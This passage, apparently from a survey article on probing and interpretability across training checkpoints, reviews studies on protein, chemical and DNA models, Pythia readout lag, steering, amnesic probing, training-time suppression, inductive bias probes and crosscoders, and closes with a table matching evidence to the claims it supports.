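| Binding strength of mutants | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.48 | −0.39 |

The first two rows give accuracy, and the others give a rank correlation with laboratory measurements. In the final column, only secondary structure passed Li and colleagues' threshold of 0.9, and it did so on all three of its test sets. Li and colleagues conclude that the other tasks rely on simple features learned early. Scores on those tasks tended to level off after the first three to five layers, while secondary structure kept improving with depth. Contacts may behave like secondary structure during training, since Rao and colleagues found that contact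 precision was linearly related to perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

The correlations are weaker evidence about training time than they look. Their p-values match 12 data points, so the calculation pooled four checkpoints from each of three model sizes. Every checkpoint of a larger model had a lower loss than any checkpoint of a smaller one. If larger models always scored higher, the correlation would average about 0.9 even if each model's scores were in random order across its four checkpoints. But a correlation of exactly 1.00 requires the score to rise at every checkpoint of every model, which happened for secondary structure on two test sets. For the other tasks, scores could have risen steadily within each model despite a low correlation if the larger models did no better than the smaller ones.

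The checkpoints also start late. The largest model has none between the untrained network and step 78,810, so they can't show exactly when its early features appeared.

A good score on one of these tasks doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned the relevant biology in training. On the virus mutants, the CARP model with 38 million parameters scored 0.49 with both the trained and the shuffled weights, and an untrained network scored 0.40. Raw letters alone scored 0.00, so if they had been the only baseline, all of the 0.49 would have looked like learned biology. Better scores from larger models aren't proof of learning either, because untrained networks improved with size about as much as trained ones did on two of the tasks.

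### Why the last layer can mislead

The choice of layer also affects these comparisons. In *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models*, Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to every layer of 13 fully trained models on 15 tasks. With linear probes, the last layer was best in only 21% of the 186 combinations they could test.

That percentage alone shows little, because if a model had 30 equally good layers, the last would score best by chance only about 3% of the time. The shapes of the curves are better evidence. For properties of whole proteins, scores rose quickly, peaked in the middle layers and fell in the deepest ones. For properties of single residues, including secondary structure, they rose through almost the whole network. Joeres and colleagues suggest that the deepest layers specialise in predicting residues, which is what the model is trained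 to do. When they fine-tuned one ESM-2 model on six whole-protein tasks, its scores generally rose from layer to layer. Intermediate layers were also useful in *Protein Language Models Diverge from Natural Language* (Hart, Han and colleagues, 2026), where letting each prediction come from one of them raised scores on non-structural tasks by 0.4 to 7.01 percentage points.

If that specialisation grows during training, last-layer scores may have hidden later gains on some of Li and colleagues' whole-protein tasks.

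### Substructures in molecules

Chemical language models read molecules as text in a notation called SMILES. Benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms, is written c1ccccc1. The lowercase letters mark atoms in an aromatic ring, which is a particularly stable kind, and the two 1s mark the atoms that bond to close the ring.

Karnysheva, Klakow and Lee (2026), in *Probing Chemical Language Models*, tested whether such models encode 78 substructures, which they labelled using the chemistry software RDKit. They fitted linear probes to the CLS vector at each layer of eight pretrained models and six untrained ones. Probes on the untrained models already identified rings well at the first layer, probably in large part because they only had to detect the lowercase letters.

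Pretraining helped most with substructures that the notation doesn't mark as plainly. Every model improved considerably on carboxylic acids, phenols, amides and ketones. But they all got worse at identifying thiazole, thiophene and furan, three aromatic rings that contain sulphur or oxygen, and most lost information about halogens in their upper layers. Karnysheva and colleagues describe these substructures as unlearned and suspect that an imbalance in the training data is the cause.

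The choice of pooling could also explain the apparent loss. As with RoBERTa, these models aren't trained to produce a summary at CLS. Pretraining could leave information about a furan ring at the ring's own tokens while less of it reaches CLS. Taking the highest probe score over all positions would help distinguish this from real loss. The study also compares only the start and end of training, so it can't show whether the models first improved on these rings and then declined.

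### Position in bacterial promoters

Datta and colleagues found that whole-sequence probes on frozen DNA models identify promoters well. But a promoter also depends on how its parts are arranged. In the bacterium *E. coli*, a common type of promoter has two short elements about 17 letters apart, the −35 box (TTGACA) and the −10 box (TATAAT). An UP element, a stretch rich in A and T, can offset a mutation that weakens the −10 box, but only if the UP element lies upstream of the −35 box.

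Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *The Mechanistic Invariance Test*, built 650 sequences to test whether five DNA models follow this rule. Some had a weak −10 box, some also had the elements that compensate for it, and some had the same letters with the UP element in the wrong place. A model that follows the rule should give the correct arrangement a higher likelihood than the other two.

HyenaDNA gave compensated sequences a higher likelihood than weak ones in 63% of comparisons, the best result of the five models. But it gave the correct arrangement a higher likelihood than the misplaced one only 48% of the time, and all five models scored between 40% and 52% on that comparison, where guessing would give 50%. In the three models tested further, likelihood rose with the share of A and T in the sequence, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Evo2-1B, which has a billion parameters, gave a slightly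 higher average likelihood to sequences with the UP element in the wrong place than to those with it in the right place.

A model with about 100 parameters and the positions built in got 98% of the arrangement comparisons right. Its success was almost guaranteed, so Cheng and Zhang also tried a version with only the required order and spacing built in, and it still got 92%. The task is therefore solvable, but the DNA models had to learn these biological rules from sequences. HyenaDNA had little chance to learn them, because its training data was the human genome, which doesn't use these bacterial promoters.

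The test measures likelihoods, so it does not show what a probe could decode from the models' hidden states. Those states could record where the UP element lies even if a preference for A and T outweighs this weaker signal in the likelihood of a whole sequence. Probing the finished models for the element's position relative to the −35 box, with the share of A and T held constant, would show whether they record it.

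## Whether the model expresses and uses what a probe can read

Tests of a model's outputs and tests of its hidden states can lead to different conclusions about the same feature. In the study of engineering sketches, for example, probes identified geometric relations that the models usually misnamed when prompted. One source of such gaps is the readout, the final matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score, or logit, for each token. Training has to adjust this matrix along with the rest of the model.

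### How the readout affects dates

Each token *v* has its own row *w_v* in the readout, and its logit is the product *h* · *w_v*. *Learning to Read Out* splits the change in a logit between two checkpoints into three terms. With a prime marking the values at the later checkpoint, they are

$$\ell'_v - \ell_v = (h' - h)\cdot w_v \;+\; h\cdot(w'_v - w_v) \;+\; (h' - h)\cdot(w'_v - w_v)$$

The first term comes from the change in the hidden state, the second from the change in the readout, and the third from both changing together. The logits alone don't show which term caused a logit to rise.

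Suppose the hidden state for the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" is (1, 2), where the second number marks a plural subject. Early in training, the output matrix's row for "are" minus its row for "is" might be (−0.5, 0.1). The difference in logits is then −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3, so the model gives "is" the higher logit. If training changes the difference between the rows to (−0.5, 0.6) and the hidden state stays the same, the difference in logits becomes −0.5 + 1.2 = 0.7, and "are" gets the higher logit. A probe that reads the second number would detect the plural subject both times.

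Pythia-1B behaves this way at step 1,000. For this prompt, its own readout scores "is" above "are", while the final checkpoint's readout, applied to the same hidden state, scores "are" above "is". Across a set of such prompts, swapping in the final readout raised accuracy from 80.0% to 92.5%. But accuracy fell to 56.6% when the researchers first rotated the final readout to match the early one as closely as possible. A rotation preserves the distances and angles between the readout's rows, so the gain must depend on where the rows point relative to the hidden states, not only on how they are arranged relative to each other.

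The gap between probe and output was larger in Pythia-6.9B. By step 512, a linear probe identified the subject's number almost perfectly, but the model still chose between the two verb forms at chance. Probes given only the prompt's tokens also stayed near chance. The researchers tried the readouts of all the intermediate checkpoints on these hidden states, and even the best did no better than guessing. Slow learning in the readout therefore can't fully explain the gap. The hidden states probably also had to change so that subject number lay along a direction that separates "is" from "are".

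The early readout clearly lagged in predicting ordinary text. Applying the step-1,000 readout to Pythia-1B's step-256 hidden states lowered prediction loss by 1.50 nats on Wikipedia articles in nine languages. An intermediate readout still did better than the model's own after rotation.

To find when the readout changes most, the researchers fitted one set of sparse features to its rows at 32 checkpoints. In three Pythia models, several kinds of change peaked together between step 512 and about step 1,600, or 0.4–1.1% through training. Word categories such as animals became readable from the rows around the same time. In OLMo-2-7B, the peak came at 1–3% of training, but it wasn't clearly distinguishable from chance.

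The Pythia window includes the end of the warmup, when the learning rate reaches its maximum. The researchers therefore trained four 31-million-parameter models on the same text from the same starting weights. Three differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was a quarter of, equal to, or four times the usual rate. The median readout feature peaked at steps 128, 64 and 32 respectively. In the fourth model, halving the warmup didn't move the peak.

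A faster readout also closed the gap between probe and output sooner, by step 1,024 in the two faster runs and by step 2,048 in the slowest. After 0.27 billion tokens, the fastest run's loss was 2.08 nats lower than the slowest run's, but by the end all the losses were within 0.06 nats of one another.

An onset date estimated from the model's outputs can thus be too late by the time the readout takes to catch up, and a training setting that hardly affects the finished model can shift that date. The problem is worst in the first few per cent of training, when many onsets occur. Its size in large models is uncertain, because each small run was done only once and the readout held about 42% of the parameters in those runs, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B.

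### When the probe is right and the answer is wrong

Late in training, a probe can still read the right task on most of the trials the model gets wrong. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* tests Pythia-1.4B on entities paired with one-word tasks. At step 1,000, the model got 330 of 400 trials wrong, and the probe picked the right task on 23% of those. At the final checkpoint, the model got 272 wrong, and the probe picked the right task on 83% of those.

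The readout does not necessarily discard a right answer that reaches the end of the network, even when the model fails to output it. In the paper's example, the right answer *Z* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the hidden state equals *Z*, and the two logits are 0 and *Z* − 2. The first logit is always larger, so the model's top choice never changes, but the second logit still depends on *Z*.

| Right answer | Hidden state | Logits | Model's answer |
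|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, −1 | 0 |

A probe on the hidden state gives the right answer on every input the model gets wrong. The second logit also identifies the right answer every time, so the readout preserves this information, but it never gives answer 1 the higher score.

A fairer test fits one decoder to the last hidden state and another to the logits of the candidate answers, then compares them on the model's errors. At the final checkpoint, the hidden-state decoder gave the correct answer on 14.0% of these errors and the logit decoder on 18.1%, with no detectable difference in log loss. At step 1,000, the logit decoder had the lower log loss. These results do not support the idea that the readout loses the answer.

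But the test was too weak to rule that out. Guessing among the six tasks in the prompt gives 16.7%, so neither decoder had learned much. Each had only 20 training examples per answer and was tested on prompts with new wording.

In the next experiment, the researchers steered the model. Whenever the probe and the model disagreed, they pushed the hidden state at one layer away from the model's answer and towards the probe's, by half the hidden state's length. They also tried pushing it towards the true answer or in a random direction. The table shows the share of errors that each method corrected.

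| Model and step | Towards the true answer | Towards the probe's answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, 1,000 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Pythia-1.4B, 8,000 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| Pythia-1.4B, 143,000 | 89% | 64% | 8% |
| Pythia-6.9B, 1,000 | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| Pythia-6.9B, 8,000 | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| Pythia-6.9B, 143,000 | 87% | 55% | 8% |

Steering towards the probe's answer could improve during training because the probe chooses better targets or because the model responds more strongly to steering. In the smaller model, the response to steering towards the true answer was already strong at step 8,000, so most of the later gain probably comes from better targets. The probe's accuracy on errors also rose from 23% at step 8,000 to 83% at the end, which fits this explanation. But those accuracy figures come from a separate set of trials, the steered layer changed between checkpoints,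 and the saved results don't record the target and outcome for each trial. In the larger model, both columns rose a lot after step 8,000, so both explanations may apply.

Steering can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. At step 8,000, steering towards the probe's answer lowered the smaller model's accuracy over all trials from 25.5% to 23.8%, but at the end of training it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%. The later result shows that the direction can control the answer, but the model may normally choose its answer in some other way.

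### Removing a feature

Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which tests whether a model uses a feature by removing that feature from the hidden states and measuring how much worse the model's predictions get. The method fits a linear classifier for the feature, then removes the part of every hidden state that the classifier uses. It repeats these two steps until no new linear classifier predicts the feature better than always guessing the most common label. The rest of the model then runs on the altered hidden states.

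The method has two controls. One deletes the same number of random directions, because any deletion may reduce performance. The other gives the true labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrains the final step. If performance recovers, the loss of the labels is enough to explain the drop.

These results are for BERT's last hidden states when it fills in masked words. Before any deletion, BERT correctly predicted 57.0% of the words used for the first three rows and 57.7% of those used for the others.

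| Deleted feature | Probe accuracy | Words right after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 84.4% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 78.3% | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Type of link to the head | 71.2% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Names | 90.7% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| End of a phrase | 83.2% | 56.2% | 57.3% |

Deleting the distinction between nouns and other words had barely affected performance, but deleting the distinctions among all 12 parts of speech lowered it by 24 points. A probe identifies the start of a phrase slightly more accurately than it identifies part of speech, yet deleting the information about phrase starts lowered performance by less than a point. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last one.

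The row for link types is uninformative because the method deleted up to 820 directions from hidden states with only 768 dimensions, leaving nothing in them for the model to use.

The main objection to testing by deletion is that it can damage other information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the experiment with more precise methods. For each label, mean projection deletes the direction from the average of all other words to the average of the words with that label. For link types, it deletes 41 directions, while the original method deleted 779. The table gives accuracy on unmasked words, which is 94.1% for BERT before any deletion.

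| Deleted feature | Original method | Same number of random directions | Mean projection | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Type of link to the head | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |

With the original method, random deletion did more damage than deleting the feature in two of the three cases, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses the feature. With mean projection, deleting the feature always did more damage than random deletion. LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a label, gave similar results. BERT seems to rely on information about link types, but far less than the first experiment suggested.

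Even precise deletion can leave nonlinear traces of the feature and remove correlated features. The later layers also weren't trained on such altered hidden states, so they might fail on them even if they don't normally depend on the feature.

Replacing a feature is often more convincing than deleting it, because the researcher can predict a specific new output. General damage might make a model worse at choosing between "is" and "are", but is unlikely to switch the verb whenever the researcher switches the subject's number. In the Othello model, reversing a piece from "mine" to "yours" along the probe's direction led the model to predict moves that were legal on the altered board, although the edit needed tuning and worked imperfectly.

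### Features the task never needed

Models can also carry features that don't help with their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. One group trained only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help. A second group trained on an equally large set of pairs with mixed tenses.

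The researchers then probed both groups for tense on sentences with new verbs. Accuracy was 78–83% for the past-tense group and 80–83% for the mixed group, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from word vectors pretrained on other text. With random initial word vectors, accuracy was only 61–64%, but was again nearly the same in the two groups.

In an artificial version, the task depended only on the first letter of each string, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could still detect "c" well above chance. Networks with larger hidden states retained this information better, perhaps because they had less need to discard anything. A network with random weights would probably preserve some of it too.

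*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) makes the same distinction in models trained on nested brackets, where features such as nesting depth have exact values.

Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probing result can be more meaningful than a positive one. This holds only if the probe can find the feature in the form the model uses, which the black-or-white probes in Othello could not do.

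### Suppressing a structure during training

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) changed the training itself to test whether a model needs a feature in order to learn, because deleting the feature from a finished model can't show this. They studied attention heads that specialise in particular grammatical links, such as from a noun to its adjective. They measured how accurately these heads' attention weights identify, for each word, the word it depends on in the parse tree.

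In three BERT runs, this score jumped near the start of a steep fall in the loss, between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Accuracy at preferring the grammatical sentence in a pair began to rise sharply soon afterwards. The order suggests that the attention pattern leads to the ability, but some other change could cause both.

The researchers therefore added a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i, j)$$

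Here *D*(*i*) is the set of words that attach to word *i*, and *γ*(*i*, *j*) is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive *λ* penalises attention along grammatical links, and a negative *λ* rewards it. These are the results after 100,000 steps:

| Training | Loss on masked words | Accuracy on sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
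| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Penalizing the attention pattern prevented the sharp rise in grammatical accuracy. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for handling complex grammar, but models without it still scored 67%, where guessing gives 50%. They accept that models eventually find other ways to represent some of that grammar. Rewarding the pattern left grammatical accuracy unchanged and made word prediction much worse.

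The penalty also suppresses more than syntax, because grammatically linked words are often close together and help predict each other. Penalising attention between unlinked words at similar distances would show how much of the damage is specific to grammar.

Removing the penalty early let the attention pattern develop, sometimes sooner and more strongly than normal. After prolonged suppression, the jump never occurred. Removing the penalty during an earlier transition, around step 6,000, produced the worst models, so the result of this kind of test depends heavily on its timing. The small advantage of the last row also disappeared with longer training.

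Even so, suppressing a feature during training shows how far a model can develop without it, which deleting the feature from a finished model can't show. A finished model might fail after the deletion only because its later layers had learned to rely on the feature.

### How a model generalises from new examples

A stricter standard is whether the structure guides what the model learns next. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) call their test of this an inductive bias probe in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. Unlike a probe in the usual sense, it changes the model's weights.

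The procedure starts with a known state for every input, such as the board after a sequence of Othello moves. It gives each state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tunes the model on a small set of labelled inputs. Then it repeats this with new random labels. If the model relies on the state, two inputs with the same state should always get the same prediction, and two inputs with different states often should not. With *φ*(*x*) for the state and *m̂_D* for the model fine-tuned on dataset *D*, the two measures are

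$$\text{respecting state} = \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big]$$

$$\text{distinguishing state} = 1 - \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big]$$

A model that makes the same prediction for every input gets the first right and fails the second. In the published results, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. One task besides Othello was to follow an agent moving along a line of five positions.

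| Model | Line: respects / distinguishes | Othello: respects / distinguishes |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, not pretrained | 0.27 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.62 |
| LSTM, not pretrained | 0.46 / 0.72 | 0.44 / 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 / 0.92 | 0.56 / 0.61 |

Pretraining on Othello made the transformer no better at treating move sequences that lead to the same board alike, and worse at telling different boards apart, although about 90% of the pretrained model's top predictions were legal moves. The models tended to treat different boards alike when those boards allowed the same next moves. A model fine-tuned to output the board itself often produced a board that was wrong but had the same legal moves as the true one.

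In a third experiment, a transformer predicted the positions of orbiting planets with an *R*² above 0.9999, but after it was fine-tuned on forces, its predictions implied a different, meaningless law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

These results are compatible with the linear probes that read Othello boards with 99% accuracy. A model can represent the board in its hidden states but, after fine-tuning, rely on something simpler, such as the legal moves. Vafa and colleagues found that models with better scores also learned new board-related tasks more easily, such as judging who has more pieces, so the scores are useful predictors. The test also doesn't require choosing whether to label pieces as "black" or "mine", since it depends only on whether two inputs have the same state. Failing it is still poor evidence that the pretrained model never uses the state in its original task.

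The comparison covered only the start and end of pretraining. Repeating the test across a series of checkpoints would require many fine-tuning runs, including 100 per checkpoint for the orbit version.

### Finding features without labels

All the tests so far begin with a structure that the researcher has chosen. A crosscoder looks for features without labels. It learns a large dictionary in which each feature is active on only a few tokens, and it fits one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. If *h_t* is the hidden state of a token at checkpoint *t*, the crosscoder computes

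$$f = \operatorname{act}\Big(\sum_t E_t h_t + b\Big), \qquad \hat h_t = D_t f + b_t$$

where act is a function that sets most entries of *f* to zero. Fitting makes each *ĥ_t* close to *h_t* while keeping *f* sparse. The activations *f* are shared, but each checkpoint has its own matrix *D_t*, whose column for a feature gives that feature's direction there. The length of the column shows how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint.

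In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) fitted crosscoders to the middle layer of two Pythia models at 32 checkpoints. Some features were present in the random starting weights and later faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, and feature directions before and after that step were almost perpendicular. Features that respond to the previous token appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features that help continue a repeated sequence appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

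They then estimated how much each feature contributed to choosing the right verb in phrases like "The teachers near the desk are". They multiplied each feature's activation by the gradient of the verb score with respect to that activation, averaging the gradient over intermediate activations. Features for plural nouns became important first, followed by features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". Deleting a few tens of the top features was enough to disrupt the model's choices, so the estimates identified features that mattered.

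*Crosscoding Through Time* compares these effects between checkpoints. For each feature, it estimates how much deleting the feature would favour the wrong verb, then divides the size of the effect at one checkpoint by the total over all of them:

$$\text{RelIE}_t = \frac{|\text{effect}_t|}{\sum_{s} |\text{effect}_s|}$$

In Pythia-1B, a feature for plural nouns that describe people, such as "students", scored 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A feature for prepositions scored 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 at the same checkpoints. New features therefore kept becoming important after accuracy on the task had levelled off. Each score is a checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect across the three checkpoints, so even a feature with tiny effects can score 0.99 at one of them. For this reason, the study compares only the features with the largest effects.

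Crosscoders can find features that nobody thought to label, and estimating a feature's effects comes closer to measuring whether the model uses it than a probe score does. But like a probe, a crosscoder is a fitted linear reader of hidden states, so it can split one feature into several or miss a curved one. Someone also has to name each feature by looking at the text that activates it, which is subjective. Gradients only approximate the effect of deleting a feature, and actual deletion has the problems already described.

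The choice of checkpoints can also change the timeline. *Learning to Read Out* fitted a crosscoder to Pythia-1B's readout and found that 24% of features peaked early and then decayed. That share fell to 0.02% when the researchers left out the checkpoints before step 256.

### What a study may claim

| Evidence at a checkpoint | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The probe beats its untrained and input-only baselines on held-out data | Training has made the feature easier for this kind of probe to read |
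| The model's own output prefers the answer that depends on the feature | The model expresses the feature on this kind of input |
| The probe is right on trials that the model gets wrong | The feature is decodable there, with the cause of the errors still open |
| Deleting the feature does more harm than random deletion, and restoring the labels repairs it | The output depends on information at this layer that goes with the feature |
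| Replacing the feature's value changes the output as predicted | These directions can control the output |
| An ability fails to develop when training suppresses a structure | Under this training procedure, the ability depends on the structure or on something the suppression also removed |
| After fine-tuning on a few examples, the model treats inputs with the same state alike and different states differently | The state guides how the model generalises |
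| A crosscoder feature has a large estimated effect, and deleting it confirms the effect | The model relies on that feature for this task, whatever its correct name |

The step at which a probe can first read a feature doesn't establish when the model began to use it. If a probe first reads subject number at step 512, and deleting it from the finished model harms verb choice, the study has dated decodability but has evidence of use only at the end of training. To find when use began, researchers would have to repeat the deletion or replacement at each checkpoint. They would also have to refit the directions each time, because directions fitted at one checkpoint may miss a feature that has moved by another.
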